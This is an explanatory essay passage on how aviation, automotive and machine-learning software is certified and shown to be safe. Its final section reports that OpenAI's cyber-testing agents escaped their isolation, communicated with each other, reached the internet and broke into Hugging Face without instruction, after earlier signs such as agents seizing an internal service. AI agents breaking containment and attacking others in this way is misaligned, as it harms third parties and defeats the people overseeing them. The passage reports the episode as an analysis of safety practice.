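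By then, Boeing had redesigned MCAS. It now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

The FAA certified the largest variant, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), it is the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law, and the FAA required an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. A 2022 law gives manufacturers a year to fit the enhanced system to new aircraft and operators three years to fit it to existing ones. It is too early to know whether the reforms have made approvals more reliable, because certification failures as serious as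 MCAS are rare and can take years to appear.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose dropped. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the preliminary finding that the software design of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which commands the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, may have contributed.

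JetBlue's technicians used flight recorder data to trace the problem to one of the aircraft's ELACs, which they replaced. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that Airbus told operators on 28 November that ELACs with software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. EASA issued an emergency order the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight with passengers.

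ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) gives the size of the recall. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each. On newer aircraft, airlines could simply go back to the previous software version, L103+, while some older ones needed new hardware. The faulty version could therefore have been on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, but the cure was quick because the industry had kept a working earlier version.

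The consequences could have been much worse than 22 minor injuries. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which in July replaced the emergency order, warns that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. It keeps the ban on L104 but allows other approved versions besides L103+.

A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how software can reduce the danger from these hardware events. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the team stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the others. The equipment also had duplicate channels, so the software was an additional defence.

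Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, without enough protection in the software, though he calls this a guess. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus have a different theory, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem when one ELAC handed over to another, and they point out that the French notice mentions such a handover but not radiation. The theories may be compatible, since a corrupted value could have caused a handover. The NTSB has not published a final cause.

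If Airbus is right, an update made a proven computer less safe, and the certification process did not catch it. The aviation system also worked well in this case. Investigators looking into a brief drop found a fault in a worldwide fleet, and the authorities ordered the fault removed 29 days after the drop.

### A fault that stayed in service

In September 2026 the FAA began reviewing a fault in the 737 MAX's flight management computer. When a pilot abandons a landing, the automatic guidance that follows the planned heights along the route can disconnect. This happens rarely, when the pilot has been making a precision approach on autopilot and changes the programmed flight plan. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that the fault affects versions 14 and 14.1 of the software. Boeing said the autopilot keeps working in a simpler mode, but the crew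 has extra work at low altitude, when they are already busy.

WestJet, a Canadian airline, encountered the fault in November 2024. Boeing decided in February 2025 that it was not a safety issue, and began a formal safety review only in September 2026, after receiving more information from operators. It first planned to provide a permanent fix in 2028. NDTV's *Boeing Identifies 737 MAX Software Glitch That Could Disrupt Navigation System* adds that Boeing did not know how many aircraft had the affected software, because airlines do not have to tell the manufacturer when they install an update.

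On 2 October the FAA's review board found that a software glitch in the Boeing 737 MAX raised no safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear (Versprille, 2026, *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*). Boeing and the FAA were to send airlines bulletins about the glitch. The FAA had certified the smallest variant, the MAX 7, with the affected software in August.

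The board was relying on pilots to cope, as Boeing had done with MCAS. Its conclusion is still plausible, because in this failure the crew loses a convenience and can see that it has gone, whereas MCAS moved a powerful control surface in a way the crew had not read about. Some customers were nevertheless more cautious than the authority. Southwest and United refused new aircraft with the affected versions, and Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines had avoided the newer software for years because of this and other glitches. They preferred a version nearly ten years old, whose faults they presumably knew.

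### The probability of perfection

These cases make it harder to say how safe certified software is. To resolve his conundrum about correctness and failure rates, Rushby uses an idea that Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood developed in the 1990s. The idea is that engineers should ask how likely a program is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs.

The Warsaw software may well have been correct, in that it met its requirements, but it was not perfect, because a perfect program does what its requirements should have specified.

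The probability of perfection is a degree of belief, based on how people built and checked the program. Let p be the probability that the program is imperfect, and q the probability that an imperfect program fails when called upon. There are two ways to arrive at a failure:

- The program is perfect, with probability 1 − p. It then fails with probability zero, so this case contributes nothing.
- The program is imperfect, with probability p. It then fails with probability q, so this case contributes p × q.

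The chance of failure is therefore p × q, or at most that if p and q are cautious estimates. An engineer can reduce it by making a flaw less likely, by showing through testing that any remaining flaw rarely causes a failure, or both. The table shows the chance of failure for different combinations of p and q.

| Approach | Chance of imperfection (p) | Chance of failure if imperfect (q) | Chance of failure |
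|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection, usual practice | 1, assumed | 1 in 1,000, from testing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear protection, with credit for careful development | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100, from testing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aviation, on paper | 1 in a billion | 1, assumed | 1 in a billion |
| Aviation, Rushby's estimate | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000, from testing | 1 in 10 million |

The nuclear rows show how the idea could reduce testing. If a regulator accepted even a one in ten chance of imperfection, engineers would need only about 460 test demands without a failure, instead of 4,600, for 99 percent confidence in the same result.

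Aviation officially gives no credit for testing as a measure of reliability, so all confidence in the software has to come from p, the probability that it is imperfect. Rushby does not believe that DO-178B gets p down to about one in a billion, as it would have to if the lack of crashes proved a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. By 2011 software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. He therefore puts the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at about one in ten million per hour, or worse.

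That number is a rough judgment from a few incidents, not a count of failures divided by hours flown. The one in 1,000 for q rests on manufacturers' extensive testing of complete systems and aircraft. Rushby considers it plausible that this testing is sufficient, but DO-178B does not require anyone to demonstrate it. The one in 10,000 for p has no evidence of its own and is calculated by dividing the first number by q.

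The answer therefore depends on both guesses. If aircraft testing holds q to one in 100,000, the same failure rate implies that one program in 100 is imperfect, and testing explains more of the safety record and DO-178B less. Rushby also says he is cutting corners, for example by applying a formula for single demands to aircraft software, whose failure rate is per hour. His estimate is still useful for showing that a good safety record does not require nearly perfect software.

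The idea has a more practical use with runtime monitors. An engineer can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor never fails on any input. The engineer cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, since both may fail on the same hard inputs. If the main system fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the combination fails dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. The engineer still has to consider false alarms and know what the monitor should check, because a monitor built on the wrong requirements at Warsaw would have allowed the spoilers to stay down.

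### What deserves the credit

The most direct evidence that DO-178 works is that programming errors almost never appear in incident reports. The standard aims to make code match its requirements, and code in service mostly does. But Leveson found that wrong requirements also cause nearly all software accidents in other industries, many of which do not use DO-178. The rarity of programming errors therefore does not by itself show that the standard is responsible.

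A comparison between levels of the standard is less encouraging. Andy German published results from static analysis (examining code without running it) of software for the Lockheed C-130J military transport. Daniels reports that German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code. Programming language appeared to matter more. C was the worst, and SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, was the best, with a consistent rate of one anomaly per 250 lines.

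Level A had only one more objective than Level B in DO-178B, so a small difference would not be surprising. Many anomalies are also harmless, and the extra tests at Level A may find rare, dangerous faults that hardly change the total. German's result is from one aircraft and does not cover Levels C and D, but anyone who claims that Level A produces better code needs other evidence. Daniels proposed an experiment to gather some. One team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, and another would check the same program to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A, recording how many defects each step found for the effort.

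Rushby gives much of the credit to aviation's practice of investigating every accident and incident and using the lessons in later designs. The A320 recall supports his view, but the MAX shows how the practice can fail. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued a warning about the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash happened before that work was finished.

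Airliners also change slowly. According to Rushby, generations are 10 to 20 years apart, which gives committees time to update standards and keeps past lessons relevant to the next design. Vincenti calls this normal design. But a new function in a familiar aircraft can look more routine than it is. The 737, for example, dated from the 1960s, and Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system.

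Company culture is harder to assess. Rushby thought that experienced manufacturers followed the purpose of the standard and not just its wording, and he worried about outsourcing to firms with no such tradition. But Boeing had as much experience as any company when it developed MCAS, so experience is evidently not enough if managers put pressure on the people who check the work.

Pilots have masked some software faults by recovering from them. On the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor and completed the flight. Those pilots protected their passengers as the Therac-20's circuits had protected patients, but the fault remained in the aircraft for the next crew. Daniels concludes from the 777 upset that the industry may have been relying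 on automation less than it supposed. He sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails, and cites the 2009 losses of Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Air France Flight 447.

Airliners have had all these protections at once, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributes. Pilots probably deserve more credit than they get in the official argument, at least for faults that leave time to react. The standard probably deserves its reputation for catching coding mistakes, but not for catching wrong requirements. How much each protection contributes may also change as programs grow. Rushby cites a historical trend in which flight software doubles in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, the number of dangerous faults will double too.

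### Toyota

By contrast, carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves the software before sale. From the early 2000s, Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles for floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and for pedals that could stick. Some drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the engine's air valve opens.

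The US road safety regulator asked NASA for help. In a study published in February 2011, NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. They found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed cases, but wrote that this did not rule one out. The regulator concluded that the mats and pedals were the only known defects, and that many of the other drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

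Lawyers for people injured in crashes then obtained access to the code through the courts. Two of their experts, Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, testified in 2013 in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. Barr said one flipped bit could stop the task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the same task contained several of the safeguards meant to respond to such a failure. He also said NASA had believed the computer's memory could correct such errors, when in this model it could not. Koopman criticised the software's tangled design and Toyota's safety practices.

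The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and continued to deny that its software was at fault. Barr had shown a way the throttle could stick open, but nobody could show that this had happened in that Camry, because such a failure would leave no trace in the computer's memory once the power was off.

The jury's and NASA's conclusions can both be reasonable, because the jury had to decide only what was more likely than not, while NASA was looking for a mechanism that it could demonstrate and that matched the complaints. The experts' criticisms of the design are stronger than their explanation of the crash, because anyone with the code could check them. Few people had access, though, because the court kept the code and most of Barr's report confidential.

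The dispute shows how much harder it is to settle such a question without aviation's arrangements. Both Airbus and Toyota's critics described a flipped bit as a possible cause. JetBlue's A320 had a recorder that identified the computer involved, and the authorities could order a change across the fleet without waiting for proof. The Camry's owners got their first detailed outside examination of the suspected fault six years after the crash, because they sued. Nobody has reliable counts of the deaths caused by car or aircraft software, so the dispute does not show that car software kills more people.

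## Machine learning in components with a fixed task

DO-178 assumes that people write requirements and programmers turn them into code, but nobody writes out the behaviour of a machine-learning component. Its developers choose the general form of a calculation, usually a neural network, with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. The developers can then freeze the weights, which leaves a fixed program that nobody can usefully read.

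Some trained components imitate an existing calculation. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Engineers can check such a network on any input by running the old algorithm and comparing the results. No conventional algorithm can be trusted to recognise a runway in any photograph, so companies want machine learning for that job, but the network is harder to approve because engineers have no such algorithm to check it against.

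### A runway detector under DO-178

Suppose a company trains a network to find the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. The network marks the runway's four corners, and a display uses them to help the pilot line up. (The example is made up.) This is how the detector fares at each step of DO-178:

| Step | Result for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and software level | Works as before |
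| High-level requirements | Engineers can write them, but the training pictures settle what counts as a runway |
| Low-level requirements | There are none for the learned behaviour |
| Traceability | Stops at the network as a whole |
| Code review | Works for the code that runs the network, but tells the reviewer nothing about the weights |
| Tests based on requirements | Possible, if people supply the right answer for each picture |
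| Structural coverage | One picture may be enough |
| Longest running time | Often easier to find than usual |
| Configuration control and independent checks | Work, but have to cover the data too |

The safety engineers ask what would happen if the detector found no runway, or marked a taxiway instead. If the pilot can see the real runway and uses the display as an aid, the worst effect may be major, which makes the detector Level C. If an autopilot steers by the marked corners with nobody watching, the detector is Level A. The level depends on what the aircraft does with the output, so the engineers can assign it without knowing how the network works.

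A company can write a high-level requirement for a runway detector, for example that it must mark each corner of the runway to within five metres from three kilometres away. But nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light, season and country, so the training pictures have to convey that. If every picture shows dry asphalt, the company has in effect specified a detector for dry asphalt. A missing kind of runway or a mislabelled picture is therefore a mistake in the requirements, and it is harder to spot than a mistake in a written requirement. A reviewer who reads that spoilers must extend when the wheels are turning can ask about wet runways, but to find a gap in 100,000 pictures, the reviewer has to notice what none of them shows.

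Below the high-level requirements, the detector contains almost nothing that a reviewer can check by the methods in DO-178. In the spoiler program, a reviewer could trace the line that compares the wheel speed with 70 knots to the requirement behind it. In the detector, however, no single weight corresponds to the edge of a runway, and changing one weight may alter the output for many unrelated pictures.

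Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage of the code that runs a network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. That code is mostly loops of multiplication and addition. Its main decision is whether a number is above zero, and processing one picture makes the program take that decision thousands of times, with both results. In ordinary code, a routine that the tests miss shows up as a gap in coverage, but a network that goes wrong over snow has no separate routine for snow, so the tester sees no gap.

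Other steps still work well. Programmers can write the code that runs the network so that it fully meets DO-178C, since it is ordinary arithmetic. A simple network does the same number of calculations for every picture, so its running time varies less than that of a program with many branches. Developers can label and store each version of the pictures, training settings and weights as they would source code. They need to do this because training on different pictures can change the detector's behaviour even if the program stays the same.

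Independent checks matter more than before. If the people who train the network can also see the test pictures, they will tend to keep whichever version does best on them, and its score will be too high.

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, often with less precise numbers. The converted network differs slightly from the one they trained. Instructions added by a compiler have long raised a similar concern, and the remedy here is similar, which is to test the version that will fly.

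### What engineers would measure instead

EASA calls the replacement learning assurance. The developer has to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the component performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

Developers first define an operating domain, the conditions under which the component has to work. For the detector, these might be paved runways in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres and a normal angle of approach. The developers then set requirements for the data, so that the pictures cover the domain and are labelled correctly. If lighting, weather, surface, markings and terrain can each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, and the developers will have no pictures for many of them. They therefore have to use hazard analysis again to decide which combinations matter.

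Next they measure how often the detector is wrong on held-out data, meaning pictures that were not used to train it. The formula for failure-free running applies with trials in place of hours, so 3,000 approaches without an error give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If the detector fails on 10 of 10,000 approaches, the measured rate is one in 1,000, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 1.7 in 1,000.

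Each trial has to be a whole approach rather than a single picture. During one approach, a camera that takes ten pictures a second will record well over a thousand of the same runway in the same fog, and a detector that gets one of them wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. The test also has to include each kind of approach about as often as it will occur in service, because an error rate measured mostly at sunny airports in Arizona may not hold elsewhere.

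The amount of testing required may be why regulators are starting with the lower software levels. The limit for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 flight hours. If an aircraft makes one approach an hour and a single error by the detector could cause the condition, the developers need about 300,000 approaches without an error to show that it meets this limit. That is expensive, though a company with recordings from a large fleet might manage it. For a catastrophic condition, they would need three billion. Developers mostly can't check a trained component line by line against its requirements, so they have to go back to measuring how often it fails.

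Engineers also check robustness, which means that small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the output. Parnas complained that software, unlike a steel beam, lacks this property. Mathematically, most networks are more like the beam because their scores change continuously with the input, but those scores can change very steeply. Researchers have often changed an image classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A tester therefore cannot assume that the detector works on everything between two pictures that it handled correctly. For small networks, mathematicians can prove limits on how much the output changes.

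The last substitute is a conventional monitor around the component. Satellite navigation gives the aircraft's approximate position, and a database gives the positions of runways, so a simple program can reject any marked runway that is more than, say, 50 metres from one in the database. Engineers can develop that program to DO-178C at whatever level they need. It would catch a detector that marked a motorway, or a taxiway 150 metres to one side. But it could not catch a 20-metre error, and a monitor accurate enough to do so would let the aircraft land without the detector. The detector itself therefore still has to avoid small errors.

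### Standards that are not finished

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in aviation in 2019. The committee began by comparing existing standards with how developers build machine-learning systems, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Since then it has been writing a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard would add a layer between the guidelines for whole aircraft systems and DO-178C, leaving both unchanged. Engineers would use the new layer for the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, then use DO-178C for the code that runs the model.

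SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting at the FAA, gives the scope of the standard's first issue. That issue covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, but only if the component stops learning before it enters service. It goes no higher than Level C, so developers cannot use it when the hazard analysis calls for Level A or B. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, is left for a second issue. Information security and human factors are also outside the scope.

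The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. Outsiders could comment on the draft from August to mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but in late October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are planned for June 2027.

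Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both authorities had reservations about the draft. EASA worried that it would come too late for EASA's own rules. The FAA objected that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a component and too little on the finished component. It would prefer developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. This objection is similar to the National Research Council's earlier complaint about claims that rest only on a process. The FAA's position is easier to defend for a trained component than for ordinary software, because nobody has decades of service experience suggesting that a good training process produces safe networks.

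The FAA has meanwhile been approving methods one project at a time. Collins chose its altitude adviser as a trial because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, which made it Level D. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues treat this as showing that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, and the case is about as easy as possible, because the stakes are low and the network can be checked against an existing algorithm.

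The Swiss company Daedalean has attempted a harder task, detecting other aircraft with cameras, and sought Level C approval from both the FAA and EASA. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that officials had completed two of the four Stage of Involvement reviews. The company expected certification by the end of 2025.

EASA is writing general rules first. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. It includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning, where the examples come without answers, but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The comment period closed in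 March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's technical guidance has moved faster than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with nobody present. The comment period ended on 12 August. The paper explores what EASA might accept in future, so developers cannot treat it as permission. EASA has said that its first approvals will cover only supervised learning, and nothing at Levels A or B.

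A lower level is easier to justify when a pilot can overrule the component. But in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and told regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. That would have been a good question to ask about Boeing's assumptions about MCAS.

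In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends existing car standards, including ISO 26262, to components that learn from data. Much like the aviation drafts, it calls for data requirements, performance measures, an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after sale. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. It lasts three years and can be renewed once, so ISO has to review this one by the end of 2027. Carmakers can choose whether to follow it.

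### A table of collision advice becomes a network

The trained component that researchers have examined most closely is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modeled an encounter as a series of one-second steps and assigned a probability to each way the two aircraft might move. They then worked backwards from possible collisions to find the best advice in every situation. They stored the results in a table with a score for each of five advisories: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or carry on because there is no conflict.

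Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Cutting it by a factor of about 180 still leaves more than two gigabytes, which is too big for a recent flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft would be at the same height. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and passes them through six layers of 50 units. Each has about 13,000 weights, and the roughly 600,000 weights in all 45 networks fit in less than three megabytes. Together the networks are about a thousand times smaller than the table, but their advice doesn't always match the table's.

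Engineers can inspect any entry in an ordinary lookup table, but to find out what the networks would do, researchers turned to mathematical proof. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Each unit in these networks passes on its result if it is positive (the unit is "on") and otherwise outputs zero (the unit is "off"). Once the on and off units are fixed, the rest is linear arithmetic, which computers solve easily. But 300 units have 2 to the power 300 on-off combinations, which is too many to try. The program instead searches a range of inputs for one that would break a stated rule, and fixes a unit as on or off only when necessary. If it rules out every possibility, the rule holds for all inputs in that range, including untested ones.

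The researchers checked ten rules in this way. One was that the network must command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. A proof is far stronger evidence than a set of test cases because it also covers every point between them. However, the work grows exponentially with the size of the network, as Christensen and colleagues note. Image recognition networks can have thousands of times as many weights.

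The rule about turning also covers only a single decision. A network could satisfy it every time while alternating between left and right turns each second until the aircraft collided. To show that the aircraft avoid each other, an analyst has to model how they move in response to the advice.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions, defined as situations in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They calculated where both aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the positions in which a network would have given the advice that led to the collision, and repeated both steps. If no earlier positions remain, the collision cannot happen. If the earlier positions include aircraft more than about ten nautical miles apart, where the system is not yet active, the networks'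 advice has turned a safe encounter into a collision.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the networks cannot be tested on every possible value. Bak and Tran rounded the values to a finite set and ran the networks on each one, which works for networks of any size. When the rounded system failed, they used finer rounding until they found cases where the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide.

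Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions for the networks: perfect sensors, an aircraft that turned instantly as advised, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. A real system has to cope with much worse, so these failures count heavily against the prototype. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. A collision shows that a network can pass sensible tests of individual decisions and still fail at its only task, avoiding collisions. It does not by itself show that the compression was at fault, since the original table might have had the same gap.

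Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks reproduce the table well where there is no conflict, and worse where the aircraft has to turn. Situations without a conflict fill much of the table and are easy to learn. If they made up 95 percent of the entries, a network that got all of them right but gave bad advice in half of the conflicts would still be 97.5 percent accurate.

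Christensen and colleagues' "Safety Net" keeps the network but adds a small table of stored answers for situations where the network is known to be wrong. The program checks this table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't there. The team compared the network with the full table at every entry, so the combination always gives the full table's answer at those points. Their best networks got at least 97 percent of entries right. The complete package was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

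The "100% correct" guarantee covers only the points in the table, while real aircraft are nearly always between them. An earlier study proved agreement over whole regions, but only for two fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same height. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified open-source versions of the system, and they say the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. Most importantly, the combination can be no safer than the table, because the Safety Net reproduces the table's advice exactly, including any bad advice it gives when an intruder suddenly turns.

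The method also requires that the right answers already be known. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can always look them up in the table, though an ordinary form of compression might then be enough. Nobody could build a Safety Net for the runway detector, because there is no complete table of photographs with the runway correctly marked.

### Counting miles in driverless cars

No such table exists for driving either, but cars crash far more often than airliners, so people can learn something by counting crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the failure-free formula to the US road-death rate, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no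 deadlier than human drivers.

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they sold them. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

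Waymo has since started driverless taxi services in several American cities. By the end of September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only a claim of fewer than 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about twice the human rate.

Comparing Waymo's death rate with the national rate also requires deciding which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Blaming the Waymo would seem absurd, but the national rate includes people killed through no fault of the driver they collided with. Anyone who leaves such deaths out of Waymo's record should leave them out of the human record too.

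The useful comparisons are therefore about injuries. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash records of human drivers in the same cities. In their peer-reviewed paper, they reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. On its own safety page, Waymo reported a 91 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes over the 127 million miles.

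The insurance group Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different comparison, based on liability claims, which Di Lillo and colleagues published in 2024. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The researchers would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. Claims have an advantage over crash reports because they reflect who was to blame and injured people have a reason to file them. The reductions were nearly as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent car models, to allow for better brakes and safety equipment.

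Waymo supplied the mileage for all of these figures and took part in all of the studies, so an independent replication would be useful. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because many minor crashes go unreported and researchers have to estimate how many. Human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers, which makes them a fair benchmark for whether streets become safer, but a less fair one for whether Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo did not offer its passengers freeway rides until November 2025, so the early figures come almost entirely from city streets and provide little evidence about safety at high speeds. These objections could change the size of the reduction, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 26 expected injury claims to two.

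The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and software updates weaken it further. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat a changed program as new and start counting again. Waymo's fleet covered about 31 million miles between July and September 2025. If one version of the software had driven all of them without a death, the formula would support a claim of fewer than ten deaths per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the human rate. A fleet that replaces its software every few months would have to be many times larger for any one version to drive 275 million miles.

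The strict rule probably discards too much evidence, since each version shares most of its behaviour with the last, and a sharp rise in injuries would show up within a few million miles. But adding up the miles of different versions assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous in some rare situation, and the total cannot confirm that. An update may also fail to remove the fault it was meant to fix. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because it had sometimes let them drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said its cameras had recorded further violations after Waymo made changes to stop them.

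Cars that run the same program share its weaknesses, so their miles are less independent than those of human drivers. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights that same month, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The fleet had driven nearly all of its earlier miles with the lights working.

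## General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model is a large trained model that people use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. The same model may summarise a contract and repair a hospital's booking program. This makes it harder for engineers to define failure for such a model than for a driverless taxi, which has one job. Developers also run these models as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so they can take wrong actions as well as give bad answers.

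Nothing like DO-178 exists for general-purpose AI models. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, recent progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and developers still have to work out best practices that formal standards could later draw on. But developers have been borrowing from older safety-critical industries, and OpenAI borrowed much more after its agents attacked another company.

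### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents being tested should have had no contact with each other or with the internet, but they gained both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. No person had told them to do it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

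The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows how much the company had seen beforehand:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later ran the security response did not know about it |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
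| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
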